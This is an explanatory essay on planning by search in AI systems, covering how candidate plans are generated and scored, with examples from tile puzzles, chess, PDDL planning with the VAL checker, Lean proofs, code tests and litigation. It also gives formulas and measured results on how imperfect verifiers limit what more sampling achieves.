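# Planning by search in AI systems: when candidate plans can be tested by running them, and when nothing can score them

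## Planning by search and what it means to score a plan

In planning by search, a computer system produces several candidate plans, scores each one and acts on the plan with the highest score. Chess programs have worked this way for decades, as have programs that solve puzzles or find routes. Language models have made the method much more general, because a model can write a hundred different answers to almost any request, whether for a computer program, a bridge design or a litigation strategy, and the system around it can then submit one.

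The hundred answers help only if there is a way to tell which one is good. The difficulty of doing that varies greatly, and two cases mark the extremes.

The first is the sliding-tile puzzle, a square frame of numbered tiles with one gap. Each move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the aim is to reach a given arrangement. The usual 4-by-4 version has about 10^13 reachable positions, according to *Predicting the Performance of IDA\* using Conditional Distributions* (2014), but a program can test any single plan by making the moves and checking where the tiles end up. In experiments reported in *Rational Deployment of Multiple Heuristics in IDA* (2014), a standard search program went through an average of 268 million positions per puzzle in about 59 seconds, or roughly a fifth of a microsecond each. At that rate, a fifty-move plan takes about eleven microseconds to run. If the plan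 fails, the program puts the tiles back and tries another.

The second is a lawsuit. A plaintiff's lawyer also has candidate plans (which claims to bring, which experts to call, when to settle), but she can carry out only one of them, and she waits a long time to learn how it went. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5. U.S. District Courts* covers 355,243 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025. Only 1,462 of them ended at trial, at a median of 30.7 months after filing. The wait is shorter in England and Wales, where the Law Gazette (2026) reported a median of 55.9 weeks to trial for all but small claims. In both places, the lawyer learns only how the plan she used turned out, because she cannot go back and try the others.

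### The parts of a search

The *generator* produces candidate plans. For the tile puzzle it can be a few lines of code that list the legal moves; today it is usually a language model. A *simulator* takes a plan and a starting situation and returns what would happen. A *scorer* is anything that assigns a candidate a value, whether by running it, testing it or judging it without running it. In *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, Li (2025) found much the same division in systems that search with language models. A language model can fill any of the three roles.

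Li also sorts tasks by whether an action always leads to the same next state. A move along a path in a graph always does, but in a conversation meant to persuade someone, the next state depends on what the other person decides to say. A lawsuit is closer to the conversation.

Simulating a plan's outcome is different from scoring it. The tile puzzle obscures the difference because, once the program knows the final arrangement, comparing it with the goal is trivial. But suppose a lawyer had a perfect simulator, and it predicted a $2 million settlement next spring for one strategy and a 50% chance of $5 million in three years for another. Somebody would still have to decide which is better, and the answer depends on the client.

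*Ground truth* is whether a plan really works, which can differ from what a scorer reports. For the tile puzzle the two are the same. For other problems, researchers usually have to treat a trusted scorer's result as ground truth. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), for example, used a range of scorers on programming problems, from one that accepted every program to one that combined all the public and hidden tests. It also used that last scorer to define a correct program, so a program with a bug that no test triggers counts as correct in those experiments.

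### Having a good candidate and picking it

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

C_N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Coverage rises quickly with the number of candidates. With p = 0.27, ten candidates give a coverage of 96%. Coverage rises more slowly on real problems because they differ in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied a small language model that solved competition-style maths problems 27% of the time on average, and its coverage at ten tries was 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, and a few more tries help very little on those.

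High coverage is not much of an achievement on its own. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, note that any model which gives every possible text some non-zero probability will reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples, and the monkeys of the title would manage it too. The user, however, receives one answer. Iyengar accordingly writes the chance of success as a product:

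P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

More sampling raises the first factor. The second depends on the scorer.

The most common selection method is *best-of-N*, in which the system draws N candidate answers y to a problem x and submits the one with the highest score r(x, y). The scorer only needs to rank the candidates. A *verifier* is a scorer that accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, and the system can submit any candidate the verifier accepts.

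The difference matters most when all the candidates are bad. A verifier can reject the whole batch, and the system can then keep looking or give up. A ranking always has a top entry, so best-of-N will submit the least bad of a hundred failures without any warning. However, a ranking can separate two plans that both work. The tile puzzle allows both methods, since a program can check that a sequence reaches the goal and then prefer the shorter of two that do. In the lawsuit, an experienced partner might say with some confidence that one strategy looks better than another, but she cannot certify that it will win.

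*Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists four forms of scorer output, from least to most informative: accept or reject, a score, a ranking, and written comments. Comments can help the generator repair a plan as well as choose between plans.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can in principle be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one until one passes. If the verifier is exact, the only obstacle is how much computation the search takes. Selecting candidates by an approximate judgement of quality improves the expected result but does not guarantee a correct one.

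### When checking is easier than finding

Searching over candidate plans helps when checking a plan takes less work than coming up with one. Sudoku is the standard example. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measured how much language models gained from checking answers, averaged over many models. The gains were larger for Sudoku and 3SAT (a logic problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions) than for matrix multiplication and factual recall. Checking a matrix product offers no comparable shortcut, and checking a fact requires the same knowledge as recalling it.

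The gap can be large in messier tasks too. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared how many tool calls models needed to answer difficult questions by searching the web with how many they needed to check a proposed answer. Checking took fewer calls on most of the benchmarks, and the advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

Whether running a plan is enough to test it also depends on the exact question. Running a sequence of moves shows whether it solves the tile puzzle, but not whether it is the shortest solution, since that requires ruling out every shorter sequence.

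### What makes a scorer useful

For the purposes of search, a scorer should meet five conditions:

- It tracks the truth: plans that really are better get better scores.
- It costs little per candidate, in money, computation or expert time.
- It answers quickly, so that the result arrives while there is still a decision to make.
- It can be applied to many candidates, which rules out anything that uses up the one available attempt.
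- It keeps working when candidates are selected to please it. A scorer can be right about nearly all ordinary plans and still fail here, since search seeks out high scores and will find the plans that the scorer overrates.

These conditions can conflict, even in the tile puzzle. The search program in the 2014 timings estimated how far each position was from the goal by adding up how many squares each tile was from its place. A more accurate estimate cut the number of positions searched from 268 million to 30 million, but each position took about six times as long, so the total time only fell from 59 seconds to 40. A better scorer makes planning faster only if searching fewer positions saves more time than the extra scoring takes.

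A well-known earlier list comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, which he published in July 2025. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

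1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the check correlates with real quality as tightly as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The two lists mostly agree. Tracking the truth combines Wei's first and fourth properties, and both lists include speed and scale. His fifth property helps search but isn't essential, since an accept-or-reject check is enough to find a working proof. For search, the main omission from Wei's list is the last condition above, because a score with low noise on typical solutions may still be noisy on the few that a search picks from ten thousand.

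Another omission is whether a task is resettable, meaning that one can start a new attempt. Andrej Karpathy lists this requirement in *Verifiability*, from November 2025, along with being efficient and rewardable. The tile puzzle is perfectly resettable, but the lawsuit is not, and would not be even if courts decided cases in an afternoon.

Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also notes that a benchmark without his first four properties would struggle to become popular. So there are few measurements of AI on hard-to-verify tasks to compare with, and the record of solved benchmarks cannot by itself show that verifiability made the difference. He also argues that fast, accurate checks allow many training steps, each of which carries a lot of information, and I find this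 mechanism more persuasive than the benchmark record.

### Preparing a check in advance

Wei observes that preparation can make answers to a task easy to check when checking them would otherwise be tedious. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is slow, but if someone has already written a thorough set of tests, a machine can check any number of programs against them. An answer key does the same for a maths competition. Preparation doesn't always help this much. Wei gives the example of a request to name a Dutch soccer player, where a list of famous ones would help, but in many cases checking an answer would still take some work.

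Tests and answer keys differ in when they are available. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests included, from problems that one can check only with privileged information, such as the official answers to past competitions. Those answers are very useful for training a model, but they don't help during a new competition, when the model has no answer key.

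Training against a scorer changes the model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely on future problems. Searching while answering leaves the model unchanged and uses the scores to choose which of its candidates to submit. Guan and colleagues fit both into one scheme of searching, verifying and feeding back the results, and both need a scorer. But a trained model can later work on problems that have no scorer, with whatever skill carries over, whereas search needs a scorer for the problem it is solving.

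AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and checks them automatically, shows what search can do when candidates can be scored quickly. A typical task, as Wei describes it, is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of unit size. The method that finds the answer can be useless for anything else, because only the answer to that one problem matters. A client with a lawsuit also needs only one problem solved, but there is no quick way to score the candidate plans.

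### From chess to litigation

The table sets five domains against the conditions, with cost and speed together.

| Domain | Usual scorer | Tracks the truth? | Cost and delay per plan | Many plans? | Survives selection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules, plus an estimate for unfinished games | Exactly at the end of a game, roughly before it | Tiny | Yes | Final results do; estimates less so |
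| Formal proof | A proof checker | Exactly, for the statement as formalised | Usually small | Yes | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one |
| Code with tests | A test suite | As far as the tests reach | Usually small | Yes | Partly: wrong programs can pass |
| Structural design | Simulation, then physical tests | For the loads and failures in the model | Seconds to hours, and far more for a physical test | Some | Partly: a design can exploit gaps in the model |
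| Litigation | The court's decision; before that, opinion | The decision does, for one strategy; opinion is uncertain | Months or years for a decision | Only on paper | Doubtful for opinion |

These domains form a range, and a domain can move along it. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, argue that almost nothing is strictly impossible to verify given enough time, expertise and computing power, and that the real constraint is how much of these a check requires. In their example, a fluid simulation that takes hours to assess a design's aerodynamics is an easy check for a single prototype but a serious bottleneck for thousands of generated designs, even though it is just as accurate. Accordingly, they list engineering among the verifiable domains in one place and large-scale engineering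 among the hard-to-verify ones in another. Even in litigation, near the bottom of the range, a clerk can check in minutes whether a filing deadline has passed or whether a cited case exists, although neither check helps much in predicting who will win.

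## Search where every plan can be run: games, proofs, planning puzzles and programs

A chess program can try out a line of play with almost as little computation as a puzzle program needs to slide its tiles, but it cannot try every line. A middlegame position has around 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each player) means about 1.8 billion sequences. Even with a scorer that is exact and takes almost no computation, the program has to select which lines to search.

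### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* grows a tree of positions one at a time and steers towards the branches that look promising. The best-known program to use it is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 and which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero has a neural network that looks at a position and returns two things: a probability for each legal move, which reflects how promising the move looks at first glance, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Each pass of the search has four steps:

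1. Select: starting from the current position, the program keeps following the move with the highest selection score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand: it adds that position to the tree, along with its legal moves.
3. Evaluate: the network estimates the position's value, or, if the game is over, the program uses the actual result.
4. Back up: the program adds this value to the running average of every move on the path, flipping the sign at each level because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

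The selection score of a move a is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value the program has found after playing move a, P(a) is the probability the network gives that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have gone well so far. The second is larger for moves that have a high probability from the network but that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

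Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1, let untried moves start with Q = 0, and count the program's initial look at the position as one visit. The first passes might then go like this, with values from the point of view of the player choosing the move:

| Pass | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
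| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | B | |

The network's top-ranked move, A, leads to a slightly bad position, so on the second pass its score falls to −0.2 + 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.22 and the search switches to B. On the third pass the program follows B again and looks one move deeper, at the opponent's reply. It finds a lower value there, which reduces B's average from 0.4 to 0.25. B still scores slightly higher than A on the fourth pass, but the fifth will go back to A unless the fourth finds a value above about 0.4. When its time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most.

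The rules of chess give this process the legal moves in any position, the position that follows each move, and the result once the game ends. All three are exact and take almost no computation. The probabilities and values are only estimates, but the network learned them from millions of games scored by the rules. (A later program, MuZero, searched with a learned model of the game instead of the rules.) Good estimates also reduce the amount of search needed. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions a second when it beat Stockfish, a conventional program that searched about 60 million.

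Tree search does less well when plans are long. Every pass starts at the top of the tree, so positions far down get few visits. Gieselmann, Samson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Test-time Inference for Generative Planning Models with OCL Search* that the search therefore often builds a wide, shallow tree and explores decisions late in a plan too little. The older alternative is to keep one list of all unexplored positions and always expand the one with the lowest estimated total length, which is the steps taken so far plus a learned estimate of the steps remaining. But an estimator trained on needlessly long plans will overestimate the steps remaining. If its estimates are 50% too high, and two positions both lie on 20-step solutions, the one at step 5 gets a total of 5 + 1.5 × 15 = 27.5 and the one at step 15 gets 15 + 1.5 × 5 = 22.5. The search therefore expands the deeper position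 first, although the two should tie.

Their method avoids this by keeping a separate list for each depth, so the estimator only ranks positions at the same depth. Across four planning domains, on problems with known shortest solutions, it found a shortest plan 87.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for Monte Carlo tree search with the same computing budget. Both methods had exact rules, so the gap comes entirely from how they chose what to run.

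### Proposing a plan and checking it

A language model can also write a whole plan and pass it to a program that checks it. Researchers usually study this with puzzles written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for listing the possible actions, the conditions each requires and the changes each makes. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand can take block 1 off block 2 only if the hand is empty, block 1 is on block 2 and nothing is on top of block 1.

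The usual plan checker is a program called VAL. Suppose blocks 1, 2 and 3 form a tower with block 1 at the top, and a model proposes to lift block 1 off block 2 and then block 2 off block 3. VAL checks that the first action's conditions are met, then updates the state to show the hand holding block 1. The second action requires an empty hand, so VAL rejects the plan and reports the failure at step 2. The model can then insert a step that puts block 1 on the table. If every step is legal, VAL also checks that the final state meets the goal.

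Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, built a general design around this loop. A language model proposes a plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics such as VAL test correctness, while soft critics, which may also be language models, judge qualities such as style. A controller combines their feedback into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until the plan passes at least all the hard critics. People help to write the formal rules for a domain and fill in the details of a problem, but they stay out of the loop to avoid coaching the model towards the answer.

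With this division of labour, any plan the system returns is correct by the rules its critics use, however unreliable the model is. But the system can return nothing if the model never proposes a workable plan. On average, only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 produced alone in their earlier tests were executable and reached the goal. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the success rate was 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a package-delivery puzzle. It was only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and conditions. VAL was just as accurate there, but GPT-4 rarely proposed a valid plan.

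### Can the model do the checking?

A model that could criticise its own plans would save the work of writing a formal checker. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared self-criticism with formal checking, using GPT-4 and 100 problems of each of four types. The Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers to make 24, and graph colouring asks for colours on a network such that no two connected points match. The other two types were the Blocksworld puzzles. The feedback loops ran for up to 15 rounds.

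| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | External checker, says only "wrong" | External checker, reports first error | 25 fresh attempts, external checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 14% |

Self-checking made things worse on three of the four, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. After rejecting a correct answer, the loop continued and often ended with a wrong one. An exact checker prevents this by accepting the first correct answer.

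The last column shows results without feedback, where GPT-4 got the same prompt repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer. This did better than either kind of feedback on three of the four problems, although GPT-4 had more attempts. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Their Blocksworld results don't really fit this, since reporting the first error raised success from 60% to 87%. Knowing which step failed seems to help when only that step needs repair.

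GPT-4 failed at checking its own plans, but later models have done better. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on small Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3% with no external checker. Their prompt gave the model the formal rules and told it to check each action's conditions in turn and write down the resulting state, as VAL does. A majority vote over five such critiques brought the results very close to those of a loop with an external checker.

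On a hard version of Logistics, the method only raised success from 18.9% to 32.8%, and a smaller model, Gemma-2 27B, did not improve in Blocksworld. The method also depends on the puzzles' complete written rules, which let a careful reader tell whether each step is legal. Wherever such rules exist, VAL can apply them with less computation and without mistakes.

### Planning results since 2025

Language models can now plan, contrary to earlier claims. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, using eight domains from an international planning competition. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks and solutions of over a thousand steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245 tasks, each in a single response without tools. The strongest conventional planner tested solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro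 still solved 231 when the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, the change that had made earlier models fail.

Its lead did not hold in every domain, however. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches, where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where the best planner solved 34. The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

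Gemini solved 245 tasks and failed 115, and the failures matter as much as the successes for reliability. A conventional planner returns no plan when it fails, but a language model may return one that looks fine and breaks at step 180. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every plan through VAL before counting it, and a user who meant to act on a plan would need to run the same check.

External help now adds little for some strong models, at least on easier tests. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a pipeline built around PDDL raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate on four standard planning tasks from 76.6% to 91.6%, but Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without it.

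A system can also check a plan before the model finishes reasoning. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) paused reasoning models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had them write out the plan implied by their reasoning so far, and checked it with VAL. If the plan was valid, the system stopped and returned it. If a step was illegal, the system inserted the error into the model's reasoning. If the plan was only incomplete, the model continued.

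Checking plans during the reasoning matters because models can find a correct plan and then abandon it. In an elevator-scheduling puzzle, a 32-billion-parameter model had already reached a valid plan in 84% of the cases where its final answer was wrong. Over five domains, that model solved 82.8% of problems with no checker, 92.6% when VAL checked finished plans for up to three rounds, and 98.4% when VAL also checked during the reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 10.4%, 13.6% and 19.6%. An exact checker helps much more when the model often gets close to a valid plan. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 500 problems, so the technique is mainly useful where a checker exists but a ready-made planner does not.

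### Evolving programs

Evolutionary search uses the scores of earlier candidates to produce better ones. The candidates are usually programs, and a language model writes the variations. AlphaEvolve, the most prominent system of this type, is best known for finding a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method previously known for that case, which dated from 1969.

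Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), in *GenePlan*, apply the same idea to planning puzzles. Each candidate is a Python program that should solve any problem in a given domain, and the aim is to find one that produces short plans. The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a few existing programs as parents, with better ones more likely to be picked.
2. Show them to a language model, along with any error messages from running them, and ask for a new program.
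3. Run the new program on a set of training problems, check every plan with VAL and record the average length. A problem the program fails to solve counts as a very long plan.
4. Store the program with its score. After ten new programs, keep the best ten overall and delete the rest.

The preference for better parents starts weak and gets stronger within each round. If two programs produce plans averaging 20 and 30 steps, the better one is about 1.4 times as likely to be picked when the database holds only those two, and 2.7 times as likely once it holds twenty. This gives odd but promising programs some chance to be chosen as parents before the search narrows.

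Across eight domains, the evolved planners scored 0.91 on a standard measure of plan quality, against 0.93 for state-of-the-art planners and 0.64 for programs that a language model wrote by reasoning step by step without evolution. The evolved planners took half a second per problem on average, and each cost $1.82 in model fees to produce. The search runs thousands of automatic checks once, and the finished program can then solve new problems without a language model.

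Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used a simpler method, without evolution, in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. They asked a model for 25 separate programs that estimate the distance to the goal, ran each one inside an ordinary search on training problems and kept the best. Most of the improvement came from the first five programs. With programs from the model DeepSeek R1, the search solved 373 of 720 test problems, compared with 243 using a standard hand-designed estimate.

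The design is also a safe way to use an unreliable model, because the model's program only affects which positions the search examines first, and the search applies the exact rules. A bad program can make the search run out of time, but it can't make it return an invalid plan.

### How far more attempts go

With an exact checker, the system succeeds whenever at least one candidate in the batch is correct, so its success rate equals its coverage. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.05, then 59 attempts give a success rate of about 95%, and a hundred give 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

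Real success rates are well below the formula's predictions. With one answer per problem, GPT-4 solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems in the 2024 comparison. The formula therefore predicts near-certain success after 25 attempts, but the measured rate was 72%. For graph colouring, the formula predicts 99% and the measured rate was 44%.

The cause is uneven difficulty, as with Iyengar's maths problems. Suppose a model solves half of a problem set with probability 0.1 per attempt and has no chance on the other half. Its average is 0.05, as in the calculation above, but a hundred attempts will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, for a total of about 50%. More generally, the early attempts solve the easier problems, so the remaining ones are harder on average and each further attempt solves fewer. For a given average, coverage can never exceed the formula's prediction,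 and it matches the prediction only if all the problems are equally hard.

*Large Language Monkeys* measured the same slowdown on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. That is a gain of about 17 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts, whereas the simple formula predicts 97% after twenty attempts. (The tests used to judge the fixes are imperfect.) Because the same model scores 15.9% or 56% depending on the number of attempts, a count of problems solved over all attempts isn't comparable with a success rate at a fixed budget.

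On some of the problems with near-zero chances, the model keeps producing the same wrong idea. In *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) had a model write five short solution ideas for each of 75 programming problems, then 25 programs for each idea. The success rate for a given idea tended towards either 0% or 100%, so writing more programs from the same idea made little difference.

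Their remedy is to search over ideas. The model lists a few observations about the problem, and the system forms every combination of up to two of them (five observations give sixteen combinations, including the empty one). From each combination the model derives further observations, then a strategy, then a program. It also writes an alternative after being told that its first strategy is wrong. On competition programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% with one attempt and 55.6% with 200 ordinary attempts, but 77.0% with 200 attempts spread over different plans. Many of the observations are false, but this does no harm because the tests reject the resulting programs. Deliberately producing strange ideas would be much riskier in a field without such tests.

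### What an exact checker certifies

Somebody has to write the rules that a checker applies. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues gave this job to language models. The model writes two functions, one that lists the possible next states and one that recognises the goal, and an ordinary search algorithm uses them to look for a plan. The system runs both functions on a few test cases and sends any failures back to the model for correction. For most of the models the researchers tried, at least one of five runs produced code that solved every problem in a domain.

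In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones around a warehouse, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a function that checked whether walls blocked a stone but not whether other stones did. The code passed all the test cases but solved none of the puzzles, because the search returned plans in which stones moved through one another. Adding a check that no two objects share a square raised the best run to 82%. The researchers caught the invalid plans because they also had the official rules in PDDL and could run VAL. In a new domain, with only the model's version of the rules, the search would have reported these plans as successes.

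Mathematics has the strictest checkers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows. A system can therefore search for proofs with the same methods used to search for plans. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, for example, combined Monte Carlo tree search with feedback from a proof assistant.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can rely on Lean to check the argument and concentrate on whether the theorem and its definitions are stated correctly. She has to follow the whole argument herself for the other results, and a subtle gap may take an expert weeks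 to find.

Reading the formal statement still takes care. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim that some natural number n smaller than 5 satisfies n − 5 = 0 is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean will accept a proof of it using n = 3. A search that tries thousands of proofs has thousands of chances to find such a shortcut, and the resulting proof will be valid for the statement as written.

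## What errors in the scorer do to search

VAL and Lean almost never misapply their rules, but most scorers make mistakes. A test suite lets some wrong programs through, and a model judge accepts some confident nonsense. A small error rate does limited harm when the scorer checks a single plan, but it does more in a search, because every wrong candidate is another chance for the scorer to make a mistake, and the system submits whichever candidate scored well.

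### The precision ceiling

Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p. A verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t (its true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability f (its false positive rate). The chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted is

a = tp

and the chance that the verifier accepts it at all is

s = a + f(1 − p)

The system draws N candidates and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. It has something to submit unless the verifier rejects all N, so it submits an answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. That answer is correct with probability a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Multiplying the two gives the formula that Iyengar proves:

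P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Adding candidates changes only the second factor, which approaches 1. Success therefore approaches a/s, the *precision ceiling*, but cannot exceed it.

Take a hard problem with p = 0.05 and a verifier with t = 0.95. The success rate for three false positive rates is:

| Candidates | f = 0.05 | f = 0.005 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 32% | 38% | 39% |
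| 100 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 100% |

A verifier that is right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong candidates caps success at 50% here, because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1. Accepting 5% of the wrong ones lets through as many as accepting 95% of the correct ones. The verifier multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by t/f, the rate at which it accepts correct candidates divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If half of all candidates were correct, the cap would be 95%. If only one in a thousand were, the cap would be 16% even with f = 0.005. The cap is therefore lowest on the hardest problems, where people most want to use search.

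The table also shows that an inaccurate verifier does little damage when there are few candidates. With ten, the three columns are only seven points apart. Iyengar proves that false positives can reduce success by at most N × f, so a fairly good verifier can be treated as exact only in a small search.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reach the same ceiling by a different method in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. Their result implies that checking improves on a single unchecked answer by up to p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, so a verifier that accepts correct and wrong candidates at the same rate adds nothing. They also show that a system which samples until the first acceptance needs 1/s attempts on average, which in the example is about 11 for f = 0.05 and 19 for f = 0.005. The verifier that accepts more wrong candidates finishes sooner, so a quick acceptance doesn't show that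 the answer is right.

Wrongly rejecting good candidates usually matters less. If t fell from 0.95 to 0.5 in the example, with f at 0.005, the ceiling would drop only from 91% to 84%, and the system could make up for most of the rejections by drawing more candidates. But it must be able to draw more. Iyengar studied a system in which a language model checked a software agent's patches (proposed fixes to a program). With one patch per bug and no check, the agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs. When the system discarded patches that the model judged more likely wrong than right, it fixed 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct patches and there was no second one to try. Drawing more candidates doesn't help if a test rejects every correct solution to a problem, for example because it requires a function name that the task never mentioned.

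### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for real tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with a few unit tests each. Other researchers had already added many more tests to make HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as ground truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false positive.

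Some of these programs had ordinary bugs that the original tests didn't catch. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program converted every number to an integer, and the original tests missed this because they contained only integers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

Among the programs that passed, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt. These models could not match that success rate even with unlimited attempts, because the share of passing programs that are correct limits the accuracy they can reach by retrying.

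Iyengar's results are compatible with this, though they seem to conflict, because Stroebl and colleagues measured how many of the accepted programs were wrong, while Iyengar measured how many of the wrong programs were accepted. On the same HumanEval exercises, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The rate rose steadily with ability across 17 models, because a strong model's mistakes, though few, are subtler and harder for a fixed test suite to catch. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept all correct programs. Then about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong (0.0135 out of 0.1135), but only about 3% of the strong model's (0.031 out of 0.931).

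A false positive rate therefore applies to a verifier paired with a particular generator, and it must be measured again when the generator changes. If the verifier gives a score, adjusting the pass mark can correct for the change. Iyengar compared 19 *reward models* (models trained to score answers) on wrong answers from a small and a large Llama model. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the large one. This pattern disappeared when the pass mark was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The same adjustment isn't possible for a test suite that only passes or fails a program.

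A wrong answer can also be worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

This again happens because the exercises differ in difficulty, even though every attempt at a given exercise has the same chance of producing a wrong program that passes. Let half of the exercises be easy (p = 0.5) and half hard (p = 0.01), with t = 1 and f = 0.02. On easy exercises 98% of accepted programs are correct, and on hard ones only 34%. After five attempts, the verifier has accepted a program for 97% of the easy exercises, so nearly everything it accepts from then on is for a hard one. If a wrong submission loses c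 times what a correct one gains, submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 4 that threshold is 80%, and the later programs are far below it.

The best number of attempts was not always so low. For Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts, so many attempts were still worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. These were also short exercises with tests written by people. The ceiling applies to any verifier with false positives, but the best number of attempts depends on the task, the model and how much harm a mistake does.

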